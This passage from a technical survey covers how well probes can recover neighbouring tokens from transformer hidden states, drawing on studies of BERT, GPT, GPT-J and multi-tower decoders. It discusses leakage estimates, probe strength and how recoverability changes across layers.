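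| of | 0.15 | 1.90 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 1.39 |
| in | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.30 | 1.20 | 1.79 |
| Weighted average | | 0.61 | | 0.17 | 0.44 |

The estimated leakage is 0.44 nats. A probe that had learned only that "York" usually follows "New" would predict the right token 80% of the time, but its leakage would be zero. Most of the 0.44 nats comes from the 20% of cases where the obvious guess is wrong.

"York" is unusual because most tokens reveal little about the one before them. In Kim's web text, the bigram baseline for the preceding token is 5.236 nats, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.5% for the correct token.

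Both losses in the estimate can be too high. If the hidden state determines the own token, as the theorem implies for causal decoders, then

estimate = leakage + excess loss of the baseline - excess loss of the probe

where excess loss is the amount by which a predictor falls short of the best possible one. A vocabulary of 50,000 allows 2.5 billion pairs, most of which are rare or absent in any sample of text. A bigram table built from too little text will therefore have a high loss and exaggerate leakage. A weak probe does the reverse, and can even make the estimate negative.

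Actual leakage cannot be negative, since a predictor can always ignore the hidden state. Pimentel and colleagues nevertheless obtained negative estimates when they compared how much BERT's vectors and fixed word embeddings reveal about parts of speech. In Turkish, the estimate for BERT was 0.13 bits lower than for the embeddings. They attribute the negative estimates to the difficulty of training good probes on limited data.

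Hewitt and colleagues suggest a better comparison, which they call conditional probing. They train one probe on the fixed embedding alone and another on the embedding together with the hidden state. For "York", the second probe always has the embedding of "York", so the hidden state only has to supply what the embedding lacks. The simple difference would penalise a hidden state that encoded "New" but no longer encoded "York".

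The choice between the simple difference and conditional probing affects comparisons between layers. Hewitt and colleagues measured part-of-speech information in ELMo, a 2018 language model built from recurrent networks. It fell from 0.20 bits in the first contextual layer to 0.16 in the second when measured by the simple difference, but only from 0.22 to 0.20 with conditional probing. Much of the apparent decline came from losing information that the word itself already provided.

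The definition is also uninformative for a causal decoder if predictors are unlimited. The theorem implies that such a predictor could always find the preceding token from the hidden state, so H(N | X, h) would be zero and leakage would always take its maximum value. The definition therefore has to limit the predictors. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) does this by choosing a family of predictors, such as all linear ones, and using the lowest loss within that family. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a vector can hold a lot of information about something while little of it is linearly usable. Leakage measured this way always depends on the kind of probe, and further layers can increase it by making information easier to extract.

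### Testing the estimate

The bigram baseline accounts for what a probe can predict from the current token, but not from the rest of the context. In "the Duke of York", if the hidden state at "York" encodes "Duke", a probe can use that to predict "of", even if no information was copied from "of" itself. This problem is clearest for the next token in a causal decoder. The model predicts that token from all the tokens so far, so a probe on its hidden states will usually beat the bigram baseline at offset +1, even though those states have no access to the token.

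Random token sequences rule out this kind of guessing. If each token is drawn independently and uniformly from a vocabulary of 50,000, only information copied from the neighbour can reduce the loss below the baseline of ln(50,000), or 10.8 nats. The previous-token head that Fittschen and colleagues traced still works on such input. Heads that respond to particular words may not, and the input contains no familiar phrases whose parts an MLP would combine, so results from random sequences may not carry over to ordinary text.

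Leakage should be zero in the embedding layer, before any attention. A positive estimate there points to a fault in the baseline or the data. A negative estimate is less alarming, because a linear probe with only 768 coordinates cannot reproduce a full table of 2.5 billion pair probabilities, so its loss will probably exceed the baseline's. It is therefore safer to compare later layers with both the table and the same kind of probe on the embeddings. BERT needs extra care because it adds position vectors. A probe can learn from position alone that the token in second position always follows the marker that opens the input.

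An untrained network shows how much mixing the architecture produces by itself. In Kim's 12-layer decoder with random weights, a linear probe on the last layer predicts the preceding token with a loss of 7.11 nats, for an estimated leakage of -1.87. Training reduces the loss to 3.98. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (2018) reports the opposite effect in recurrent networks, where trained networks were worse than untrained ones at revealing the identities of nearby words. The results probably differ because a recurrent network passes its state from each word to the next, so recent words persist even with random weights, whereas random attention tends to spread over the whole context and dilute any one neighbour.

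Overlap between training and test data can also inflate a result. If the same sentence appears in both, the vector at "York" is identical, and a probe may have memorised the answer. Brunner and colleagues therefore keep all the tokens of a sentence in the same part of the data. Kim instead trains on the first 512 positions and tests on the next 512. This split alone does not stop a name that recurs through a document from appearing in both parts.

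A stricter test keeps particular pairs out of the training data. The probe might be trained on "New" before other words and "York" after other words, but never on "New York". If it can still recover "New" from the hidden state at "York", it has learned to recover the preceding token in general. If it fails, the hidden state may still identify "New" in a form specific to that phrase. The ordinary baseline is unsuitable for this test because a table built without the pair gives it almost no probability, which makes leakage look much larger than it is.

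Another way to rule out guessing is to keep the position's own token fixed. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) does this for 1,500 common pairs such as "social security", while testing the features that interpretability tools extract from a model. Half of the 3,200 examples for each pair contain both words. A quarter have the second word without the first before it, and a quarter have the first word without the second after it. For "New York", a probe would have to separate the city from "the Duke of York", and identifying "York" wouldn't help because it appears in both. Success only shows that the probe can detect whether "New" is there, which is easier than identifying the neighbouring word.

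### How strong a probe to use

Researchers disagree about whether a good probe should be as powerful as possible or deliberately weak.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, make the case for weaker probes. They worry that a powerful probe may learn a task itself and say little about the vectors it reads. To test for this, they gave each English word a random part-of-speech label, the same wherever the word occurred, which a probe can only learn by memorising. On vectors from ELMo, the results were:

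| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Difference ("selectivity") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |
| Network with one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 points |

The large network is barely better than the linear probe on the real task, but far better at memorising. Hewitt and Liang conclude that the large network's accuracy is weaker evidence about the vectors than the linear probe's.

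Pimentel and colleagues take the opposite view. If the aim is to measure information, a probe's loss only gives a lower bound:

information in the vector ≥ H(N) - probe loss

where H(N) is the lowest average loss without any input. A better probe raises the bound and brings it closer to the truth, so a researcher should use the best one available. They see no difference between a probe that learns the task and a vector that encodes the answer, and no reason to punish memorisation, which is part of knowing a language. They do accept that simple probes may show how easy information is to extract, and call for a proper definition of that.

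Another weakness of the control task is that its score depends on the vectors as well as on the probe's capacity to memorise. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on random labels fell substantially when the vectors came from a model with random weights.

The control task is also much less useful for neighbours. If each possible preceding token had a random label, a probe would have to identify "New" to give the right label at "York" in "New York", and that is what the experiment is meant to measure. By itself, a neighbour probe can mainly learn which tokens tend to occur together, and the bigram baseline and random sequences address that more directly.

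*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers a compromise, measuring a probe's accuracy together with the effort needed to reach it. If two neighbours can be recovered equally accurately, the one that needs a more complicated probe scores worse. Hewitt and colleagues treat the choice of probe as a hypothesis about how the vector stores information, and do not argue for one correct choice. The choice sometimes matters little. When Brunner and colleagues recovered each hidden state's own token from BERT and compared vectors by angle, their linear and non-linear probes performed almost equally well.

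A privacy test should use the strongest possible probe, since an attacker can use any method. A linear probe is more relevant to what the model itself can use, because attention heads compute their queries, keys and values as linear functions of the normalised hidden state. Even so, a linear probe is more powerful than a single head and may find a neighbour that no single head can copy. In a 12-head model with a width of 768, the probe can use all 768 dimensions, while each head's value vector has only 64.

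## Preceding and following neighbours at distances of one to three

In an appendix to their 2019 paper, Brunner and colleagues tested how well probes trained on BERT's hidden states could recover the token one, two or three places before or after each position. If a text segment ends with "moved to New York last spring", the tokens to recover at "York" are "New", "to" and "moved" on the left, and "last", "spring" and BERT's end-of-segment marker on the right.

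### Six neighbours in BERT

The experiment used the smaller BERT and 408 sentence pairs of 26 to 92 tokens, 21,723 tokens in all. Each probe uses regression to predict the neighbour's input embedding, followed by the usual search within the sentence pair. The linear probe is a single 768 by 768 matrix, and the non-linear one has a hidden layer of 1,000 units. Brunner and colleagues trained two versions of each, one to match the angle of the correct embedding and the other its exact location.

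The probes can recover neighbours, but less accurately as distance and depth increase, and results differ between left and right neighbours. All neighbours are much harder to recover than the position's own token, which a linear probe still identifies 93% of the time in the last layer. Brunner and colleagues plot the neighbour rates but do not state them in the text, so the experiment is better evidence for this ordering than for any particular rate.

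The experiment has no bigram baseline, so these rates don't separate leakage from what the probes could guess from the current token alone. Guessing gets harder with distance, since "York" narrows down the token before it far more than the one three places back. Success would therefore fall somewhat with distance even if attention copied all three tokens equally well. The probes can also use position information as a shortcut in the early layers, and the fading of that information may explain part of the fall with depth.

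The amount of training data may also matter. Each probe was trained on roughly 15,000 vectors, but even the linear probe has about 590,000 weights. Brunner and colleagues judged that more data would add little, but they based that judgement on probes that identify the token at the same position. Hidden states encode neighbours more weakly, so probes for them may need more examples.

Kim, Khilnani and colleagues (2023) also found in *Reconstruction Probing* that recovery falls with distance, using a method that needs no trained probe. They ran a sentence such as "Buddy chased Cookie" through a model and stored the vector at "Buddy" after every layer. They then ran the sentence again with every token except "Buddy" masked, inserting each stored vector at its original layer, and let the model fill in the masks. The model's only information about the words in this sentence came from those vectors.

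Across 10,000 sentences, the correct token was among the model's ten best guesses 22.1% of the time for BERT, 8.2% for DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) and 7.9% for RoBERTa (a retrained version). These averages include pairs of tokens far apart in the sentence. In all three models, the benefit of having the vector fell most sharply between distances of one and two tokens. The measurement combines left and right neighbours.

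Most of that benefit did not come from mixing between positions. When Kim and colleagues inserted only the starting vector for "Buddy", with its position, the models usually reconstructed the other tokens about as well or better. Full hidden states often did worse on common pairs such as "United States", where either word is enough to guess the other. Of the 100 cases where full hidden states helped BERT most, 52 involved an apostrophe next to a fragment such as "m" or "re", which is ambiguous by itself. The researchers caution that inserting these vectors may add noise, because models never see transplanted vectors in training. The method can therefore miss neighbours that a trained probe would find, but it also shows how much apparent recovery can come from guessing.

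### Left and right

Brunner and colleagues conclude from the different results for preceding and following neighbours that BERT treats left and right context differently, although nothing in its architecture or training task favours one side. This is plausible, since heads that attend to the preceding position develop separately from those that attend to the following one, and nothing makes them equally strong. But English itself might also produce a difference.

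For average loss, it cannot. Every adjacent pair in a long text appears once as a token with its predecessor and once as a token with its successor. Apart from the ends of the text, this gives

H(preceding | own) = H(adjacent pair) - H(single token) = H(following | own)

Here H is the lowest average loss achievable with the stated information. A token therefore provides exactly as much information about the token before it as about the token after it, and the same holds at distances of two and three. In Kim's web text, the bigram baseline is about 5.24 nats in both directions. If probes of equal quality show a left-right difference in loss, that difference must come from the model.

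Brunner and colleagues instead counted correct answers, and the equality does not hold for those counts. "York", "Jersey" and "Orleans" all make "New" a good guess for the preceding token, but "New" does not determine which of them comes next. Other pairs may favour the opposite direction, but these effects need not cancel out. A difference between the success rates for preceding and following tokens could therefore partly reflect how predictable English is in each direction.

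### Features and identities in five-word sentences

Klafka and Ettinger (2020), in *Spying on your neighbors*, removed most of this guessing by writing their own test sentences. All have the form "The lawyer questioned the judge", with nouns and verbs that are single tokens in every model tested. Reading each position in turn for information about "lawyer" covers four of the six neighbour offsets:

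| Position read | The | lawyer | questioned | the | judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offset of "lawyer" | +1 | 0 | -1 | -2 | -3 |

They tested the final layers of BERT and the original 2018 GPT, and the second layer of ELMo, a recurrent model. For each task, they trained small neural networks on 4,000 sentences and tested them on 1,000 others.

In most tasks, the probes had to identify a feature of a word, such as whether a noun was plural or whether a verb was in the past tense. No other word in the sentence gave a clue to the answer. In the task of identifying whether the subject was plural, all verbs were in the past tense, because "questioned" has the same form after "lawyer" and "lawyers". As a check, the researchers also ran the probes on fixed word embeddings, which do not depend on context. With these, the probes performed at chance everywhere except at the target word.

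The models' hidden states often revealed the features of surrounding words almost perfectly, but BERT's vectors at other positions revealed the subject's gender only about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT's vectors after the subject revealed its number, gender and animacy almost perfectly, though accuracy fell slightly with distance. GPT's vectors at the opening "The", before the subject, did no better than guessing.

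A harder task was to identify which of 30 nouns was the subject. Accuracy was far above chance (3.3%) but well below 100%. With BERT's vectors, accuracy was about the same throughout the sentence. With GPT's, it was at chance before the subject and, surprisingly, highest at the second "the", two places after the subject. With ELMo's, it rose slightly at the verb and then dropped sharply.

Distance therefore mattered less for BERT here than in the experiment by Brunner and colleagues. Much of the difference is probably due to the sentences used. In a fixed template, the subject is always in the same place and is one of only three content words, while ordinary text has dozens of tokens and no fixed order. In a further test of features, Klafka and Ettinger lengthened the sentences to "The lawyer who was hungry found the angry and competent judge", which puts "lawyer" four places before the verb.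 BERT and GPT gave much the same results as before, so distance alone does not determine what a vector retains about another word.

Klafka and Ettinger conclude that the models encode general features of context words more strongly than their identities, but the two kinds of task are hard to compare. A perfectly recovered yes-or-no feature provides one bit of information, while a probe that picks the right noun out of 30 equally likely ones only half the time provides at least 1.5 bits. The vectors may therefore have held more information about identity, even though the probes recovered features more reliably. Even perfect accuracy on 30 nouns would not show that a probe could identify a token from a full vocabulary.

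### Copied and predicted neighbours

GPT's results are at chance before the subject because a causal decoder can only predict the following token, whereas an encoder can copy it.

In a causal decoder, anything that a probe at "York" learns about "last" must come from "She moved to New York", and this puts a limit on every probe:

probe loss at offset +1 ≥ H(next token | all tokens so far)

The right-hand side is the uncertainty that remains even after perfect use of the text so far. This limit does not apply to recovering a preceding token, where the loss could in principle fall to zero.

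The vector at "New" gives a simple test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "She moved to New" continues with "York" in 60% of cases, "Zealand" in 20%, "Jersey" in 10% and "Orleans" in 10%. Now suppose an experimenter replaces that next token with one drawn at random from a vocabulary of 50,000. These are the best results any probe could achieve:

| Recovering the token after "New" | Natural continuation | Random continuation |
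|---|---|---|
| From a causal decoder | 60% correct, loss 1.09 nats | 0.002% correct, loss 10.8 nats |
| From an encoder | 100% correct, loss 0 | 100% correct, loss 0 |

If the random token "carrot" replaces "York" after "New", a causal decoder's vector at "New" stays exactly the same, so a probe that predicted "York" before will still predict it. An encoder's vector can change, and a probe that relies on copied token information should now predict "carrot". A probe on a causal decoder cannot exceed the decoder's accuracy limit, although a probe on a real encoder may also fall well short of 100%.

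Klafka and Ettinger ran a mild version of this test. "The" does not indicate whether the next noun is singular or plural, so chance accuracy at that position does not mean that GPT is poor at predicting ordinary text.

Copying from earlier text can help a causal decoder predict the next token. If "New York" has already appeared, an induction head can retrieve "York" when "New" appears again, so a probe at that position may recover the next token easily. But if the text continues with "Jersey" this time, the hidden state will still encode "York".

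The limit also changes if the continuation is the model's own output. When a model always outputs its most likely token, the text so far determines every later token, so a perfect probe could recover them all. Probe scores can therefore be much higher on a model's own continuations than on human-written text.

### Tokens further ahead

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested how much a single vector reveals about the next four tokens in GPT-J-6B, a causal decoder with 28 layers. They mostly measured agreement with the model's own continuation. In one example, GPT-J continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York". Counting from the position of "in", "New" is at offset +1 and "York" is at +2.

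They compared four methods:

- One linear probe predicts the later token directly.
- Another linear probe predicts the final hidden state from which GPT-J would produce that token, and GPT-J's own output layer then converts it into a token.
- The fixed-prompt method inserts the vector into GPT-J while it processes an unrelated prompt, such as a request to say more about something, and checks whether the model continues with "New York".
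- The learned-prompt method does the same but replaces the words of the prompt with ten vectors, trained to bring out the continuation.

The linear probes had 100,000 training positions, and the test used 1,000 others. These are the accuracies at the best layer for each method:

| Method | +1 | +2 | +3 | +4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, predicting the token | 85.7% | 27.5% | 19.4% | 14.7% |
| Linear, predicting a hidden state | 98.0% | 29.2% | 19.0% | 15.8% |
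| Fixed prompt | 97.0% | 20.8% | 30.0% | 36.5% |
| Learned prompt | 97.0% | 48.4% | 43.7% | 46.9% |

At +2, a bigram model built from 900,000 documents scores 20.1%. Both linear methods beat that score, and the learned prompt more than doubles it. Pal and colleagues conclude that single hidden states encode tokens beyond the next one.

However, the prompt methods also give the model the tokens in between when it predicts a later token. When GPT-J has to produce "York", it has already received "New" as well as the transplanted vector. At +4, it has received three tokens of the continuation. This probably explains why accuracy with the fixed prompt rises with distance. Only the linear rows measure how well the vector alone predicts later tokens, and their accuracy falls from about 29% at +2 to about 15% at +4.

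The choice of test positions also raises the scores, because Pal and colleagues used only places where GPT-J had correctly predicted the next token, and these are likely to be more predictable than average. At +2, the learned prompt's accuracy rose with GPT-J's confidence, from 26% when the model gave its next token a probability below 30% to 95% when the probability was above 90%. One would expect this if the vector holds predictions.

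Accuracy on multi-token names such as "New York" was 44%, 42% and 37% at +2, +3 and +4, no better than overall. Familiar names therefore do not account for the result, even though they might seem the easiest case because their tokens almost form a single item.

### Why a vector predicts beyond the next token

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) considers two explanations for why hidden states contain information that is useful at later positions. Under pre-caching, the model computes something at one position specifically because it will be useful at later positions. Under breadcrumbs, the features that help predict the next token also happen to help predict later ones. For example, identifying the place as New York City helps a model predict "New" after "Madison Square Garden is located in", and it also makes "York" predictable.

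A hidden state can help predict later tokens because the model computed something there specifically for them (pre-caching), or because what it computed to predict the next token is also useful later (breadcrumbs). To separate the two, Wu et al. (2024) trained models so that errors at later positions could not change what the model computes at earlier ones. This prevents pre-caching but still allows breadcrumbs. Small models such as GPT-2 performed only slightly worse when trained this way, which suggests that they mostly leave breadcrumbs. The drop in performance was larger at the scale of Pythia 2.8B, so pre-caching seems to matter more in bigger models.

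Training on errors at later positions also affects how well a model records the preceding token. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, gave two-layer transformers a series of random tokens, then had them produce the tokens that had most often followed "A" in that series. Recording that the preceding token was "A" does not help a model predict the next random token, but it does help with the later task. Blocking the training signal from later positions prevented the models from learning the task and made the record harder for probes to recover. In a causal decoder, training on errors later in the text can therefore lead a model to copy the preceding token as well as to predict a later one.

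Sometimes the next token depends on the one after it. English speakers choose "a" or "an" according to the sound that follows, so a model needs information about the following word before it writes the article. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) applies a Future Lens probe to the vector from which the model predicts the article, and finds that in late layers this vector helps predict the word after the article.

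Results on ordinary text are much weaker at longer distances. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained linear probes on Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models while the models continued 1,200 passages. They counted a prediction as correct if the token was among the probe's top five guesses. Accuracy fell steadily with distance. Eight tokens ahead, accuracy was no better in any layer than guessing from overall word frequency, even though the models were generating the text themselves.

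Rhyming couplets were an exception. After a model had read the first line, probes could use the vector at the line break to predict the rhyming word, on average eight tokens ahead, far better than they could predict ordinary text at that distance. This may be because attention copies the last word of the first line to the line break. If that word is "fright", a probe can learn that "night" is a likely ending even if the model has not yet selected one.

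Ma and Rui also tested whether the models use this information. They replaced the vector at the line break with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the second line switched to the new rhyme up to 63% of the time. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the replacement had almost no effect, so these two models hardly used the information that the probes had found at the line break. Changing the vector at the rhyme word itself worked much better in both.

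How far ahead a causal decoder's vector can predict depends on its training as well as on the text. *LightMTP* (Czinczoll, de Melo and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary models of about 1.4 billion parameters with models also trained to predict either several future tokens or the hidden states at those later positions. It then used linear probes on the last layer to predict tokens up to 20 places ahead in existing web text. The extra training generally improved accuracy from the second token onwards, but often made the next token harder to recover. One method was the most accurate from two to five tokens ahead, but was less accurate than the ordinary models from 12 tokens onwards.

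## How recoverability changes from the first layer to the last

A causal decoder uses the last-layer vector at "York" to predict the next token. Layer-by-layer measurements that Kim published in November 2026 indicate that the preceding token can be recovered from the vector at each position for most of the model's depth, but becomes much harder to recover in the last two layers.

### The last two layers of an ordinary decoder

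Kim trained a separate linear probe, with the same 8,193 outputs as before, for each layer of the ordinary 12-layer decoder. Kim put all coordinates on a common scale, trained each probe for 12 passes over the data, and averaged the results from two models with different random seeds. The typical probability of the right token is the exponential of minus the loss:

| Preceding token predicted from | Loss (nats) | Typical probability of the right token |
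|---|---|---|
| Layer 10 | 2.16 | 11.5% |
| Layer 12 (the last) | 3.98 | 1.9% |
| Own token alone (bigram baseline) | 5.24 | 0.5% |
| Layer 12 of an untrained network | 7.11 | 0.08% |

Guessing evenly among the 8,193 outputs would give a loss of 9.01 nats. The probe beats the bigram baseline by 3.08 nats at layer 10 but by only 1.26 nats at layer 12, so about 60% of the estimated leakage disappears in two layers. At layer 12, the probe still typically assigns the right token 3.5 times the probability that the baseline does.

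The next token becomes easier to recover in later layers, as the preceding token becomes harder to recover. At the last layer, a probe for the next token reaches a loss of 3.69 nats, compared with a bigram baseline that is again 5.24 nats.

That figure also shows that these probes fall short of the best possible linear probe. The decoder's output layer is also a linear map, applied to the normalised vector after layer 12, and its average loss on held-out text is 2.87 nats. A perfect linear probe should do about as well, but Kim's is roughly 0.8 nats worse, probably because it was trained on much less text. Probes for the preceding token may have a similar shortfall, so a better linear probe could probably achieve a loss below 3.98 nats at layer 12. The comparison between layers is more reliable, provided that learning to recover the token is not harder at some layers than at others.

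### Separate towers for storage and prediction

One explanation for the late drop is that storing context and predicting the next token interfere with each other. Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, start from the way training adjusts a decoder. They split the training signal at each position into two parts:

signal at position i = effect on the prediction at i + effect on predictions at all later positions

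At "York", the first part rewards information that helps predict "last", and the second rewards information about "New" that later positions can use. In an ordinary decoder, both parts shape the same vectors.

Monea and colleagues designed a transformer, called SPS, that separates storing context from making predictions. It inserts a placeholder after every token, so "York" has two slots. The first stores context, and the second makes the prediction. Both pass through the same layers and weights. Later tokens can attend to any earlier storage slot, but only to prediction slots from the last 64 tokens.

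For models with 1.68 billion parameters, SPS reduced the loss from 2.458 to 2.390 nats. Some of that gain comes from the extra computation, since a control model with the same additional slots, but with one slot used for both jobs, reached 2.410. Separating the jobs therefore accounts for only 0.020 of the 0.068 nats on text like the training data, but for most of the gain on four other text collections. The jobs do seem to interfere, but these experiments did not measure how well the identities of neighbouring tokens can be recovered.

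Kim measured this after giving storage and prediction separate weights as well. The storage tower is an ordinary stack of decoder layers without an output. The prediction tower starts from its own embedding of the current token and attends only to the storage tower's vectors at the current and earlier positions. It sends nothing back to the storage tower, and the model predicts the next token from the prediction tower's last layer.

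Kim built two versions. In Two-tower, each prediction layer reads the storage layer at the same depth. In Sequential, every prediction layer reads the top of the storage tower. With 12 layers in each tower, the losses for the preceding token at the top layers are:

| Model | Storage | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoder (one vector for both jobs) | 3.98 | 3.98 |
| SPS | 2.70 | 4.29 |
| Two-tower 12+12 | 2.93 | 4.35 |
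| Sequential 12+12 | 2.03 | 4.45 |

In Sequential, the typical probability of the right token is 13% at the top of the storage tower and 1.2% at the top of the prediction tower. The prediction tower takes in some information about the preceding token, with a loss of 3.44 at layer 4 (a typical probability of 3.2%), but the loss then rises to 4.45 by layer 12. In Two-tower, the prediction tower's loss rises from 2.70 at layer 5 to 4.35. In both models, recoverability declines more gradually than in the ordinary decoder.

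The storage towers hold some kinds of information better than the prediction towers, but the next token is harder to recover from their top layers. Next-token probes there have losses of 4.8 to 5.1 nats, close to the bigram baseline, compared with about 3.5 for the prediction towers.

### Prediction or depth

These results suggest that the ordinary decoder loses the record because it has to predict, not simply because the vector has passed through many layers. The best support comes from Sequential, where doubling the storage tower from 6 to 12 layers raises the loss at the top only from 1.95 to 2.03 nats. If depth alone destroyed the record, the loss should have risen more.

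Two-tower fits this explanation less well. The same doubling raises its loss from 2.09 to 2.93, although neither storage tower has to produce an output. The difference may come from how many prediction layers read the top storage layer. All 12 read it in Sequential, but only the last one does in Two-tower, so training puts less pressure on that layer to preserve a record.

The ordinary decoder has a similar problem at its last layer. No attention step follows layer 12, so no other position uses the vector that this layer produces at "York", and the second part of the training signal in the formula above is zero for that vector. The record might therefore fade simply because nothing would use it.

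SPS helps separate these possibilities. No part of the model reads its top storage layer, yet the loss there is 2.70 nats. The prediction slots, which have passed through the same weights and the same number of layers, have a loss of 4.29. This suggests that lack of use alone doesn't remove the record, and that forming a prediction causes much of the degradation. The comparison is imperfect because storage slots start from the token's embedding and prediction slots start from a placeholder. The storage loss is about 2.4 for one seed and 3.0 for the other, both far below 4.29.

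Depth itself still has some effect. In untrained networks, which have not learned to predict anything, the position's own token becomes harder to read from layer to layer. Training can evidently counteract this for information the model needs, as in the storage towers.

The two jobs also overlap more than their names suggest. The prediction tower at "York" reads the storage vector at "York" as well as earlier ones, so the storage tower contributes to the immediate prediction too. But the storage tower never has to arrange its vector so that an output layer can turn it directly into the next token. Arranging a vector this way may cause the late loss of the neighbour's identity.

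Kim repeated the Sequential experiment in a larger model, with 327 million parameters outside its vocabulary tables. The losses at the top of the storage tower were 1.99 and 1.98 in two seeds. The replication did not include an ordinary decoder, so the evidence for the abrupt drop after layer 10 comes from only two training runs of one small model. All the models learned from the same collection of web text. The probes cover only offset -1, so they don't measure how long "to" or "moved" remains readable at "York".

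A linear probe also cannot distinguish information that has been lost from information that has changed form. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, trained probes to predict a word's dictionary form, such as "walk" for "walked", from its hidden state in encoders and decoders with up to 8 billion parameters. Linear accuracy was 80% to 100% in the first layers and fell with depth. A small neural network was more accurate, and its accuracy fell less, so part of the linear decline came from information that had become harder to extract. The same could be true of the preceding token between layers 10 and 12, but measuring how much of the 1.82-nat rise this explains would require a more flexible probe.

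### The own token in larger decoders

If forming a prediction displaces information about "New", it might also displace the identity of "York" itself. Recent studies of larger decoders have measured this, and their results depend partly on how they read the vector.

Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift*, compared each hidden state in Gemma-2-2B with the model's table of token embeddings, without training a probe. The model uses this table for both input and output. For 1,000 Wikipedia passages, they checked whether the five best-matching tokens included the current token or the actual next token. Early layers mostly matched the current token and late layers the next one, with the switch at around layer 17 of 26. Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B also switched, at different depths.

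The layer at which a vector stops resembling its own token varies within a text. In one passage containing "musical chord into", the best match at "chord" had changed to the next word, "into", by layer 18. At "musical", the best match was still "musical" at layer 20, and then became "instrument". An average switching point therefore cannot be used to tell when a particular vector will switch. At the last token of a multi-token word, the vector can begin to lose information about its own token much earlier.

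Direct matching also misses information that the model stores in other directions. In *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026) trained a linear correction for each layer of eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In the two largest models, the top candidate from the corrected vectors matched the model's final prediction about 20% of the time after one layer. Without the correction, it almost never matched until late in the network.

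Some of those early hits may be easy ones, since *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) finds that early layers tend to favour frequent tokens. Even so, information about the next token may be present in Gemma before the late switch at layer 17, which may only be the point where that information takes the form the output layer needs. Kim's probes are less likely to miss information in a different form because they learn a new set of directions for each layer.

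Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, also trained linear probes for each layer. Their probes map a hidden state to the model's input embeddings and search the whole vocabulary for the token. In Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, a hidden state's own token was easy to recover in the earliest layers and hardest to recover around the middle. It then became somewhat easier to recover, but harder again near the end.

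The final decline fits the idea that prediction displaces other information, but the dip in the middle needs another explanation. Rizwan and colleagues found that this dip roughly coincides with the layers where the vectors for a text are most compressed, meaning they vary in the fewest directions. Compression cannot be the whole cause, because the researchers saw a similar dip in a model whose vectors were not compressed this way.

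They did not test neighbouring tokens. If the preceding token also becomes harder to recover in the middle layers of large decoders, Kim's small models may not show it. Trying to recover the token from a middle layer of a large model could then fail even though a later layer would work better.

### Proposed stages of processing

Researchers had already proposed that decoders work in stages, with neighbouring tokens mattering most at the start. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, suggested four, based on GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models with up to 6.9 billion parameters:

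1. Early layers combine nearby tokens into words and names.
2. The next layers build up features that depend on context.
3. From about halfway, the model turns these features into candidates for the next token.
4. The last layers sharpen the prediction by removing features that are no longer useful.

The share of attention going to the previous five tokens was highest in the early layers, as the first stage would require. Removing the first layer ruined the models' predictions, while removing a single middle layer usually did little harm. Lad and colleagues caution that the stages overlap and that different kinds of token may pass through them differently.

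The first and last stages are broadly consistent with Kim's results. Copying "New" into the vector at "York" is one way to combine nearby tokens, and removing features that are no longer useful could make neighbours' identities harder to recover in the final layers. But the 2024 study did not probe for these identities, and its attention measure shows only which positions the heads attended to.

Later work disagrees about where attention is most local. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports that attention is spread widely in the early layers (the first layer alone in some models, the first 20% of depth in others) and that late layers switch to local attention based on position. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) adds that tokens can also mix strongly in the middle layers of Llama models.

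Much of this disagreement could come from the measures. The 2026 study scores mixing by how evenly a head spreads its attention, so a head that attends only to the previous token would score zero, even though it moves information about a neighbouring token. An early layer can have a high average score and still contain a few such heads. The share of attention on the last five tokens would include these heads, but would not distinguish attention to "New" from attention to "moved".

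Local attention in late layers may not restore a neighbour's identity. When a head in a late layer at "York" attends to "New", it reads the vector that "New" has at that layer, which may already encode more about what should follow "New" than about "New" itself.

Lombardo and colleagues tested for stages at a larger scale by tracking which directions in the hidden state carry information about the next token, and how quickly those directions change between layers. They found three phases, which take up on average 20%, 59% and 21% of a model's depth. In the first phase, candidates for the next token appear. The model narrows them down in the second, and in the third it converts the remaining candidate into the form that the output layer reads.

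Deeper models have a longer middle phase, while the last phase takes up almost the same number of layers at any depth. If the late loss of information about the preceding token is part of that last phase, the token should stay recoverable through most layers of a larger decoder and be lost only in the final few. Kim's 12-layer model roughly fits this pattern, since two layers are 17% of its depth. For larger models this is still a prediction, because Lombardo and colleagues measured only information about the next token.

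### Encoders and decoders compared

The idea that training objectives determine what information a vector loses predates these studies. In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) trained three models with the same six-layer architecture on the same text. One predicted the next token, one restored masked tokens as BERT does, and one translated from English into German.

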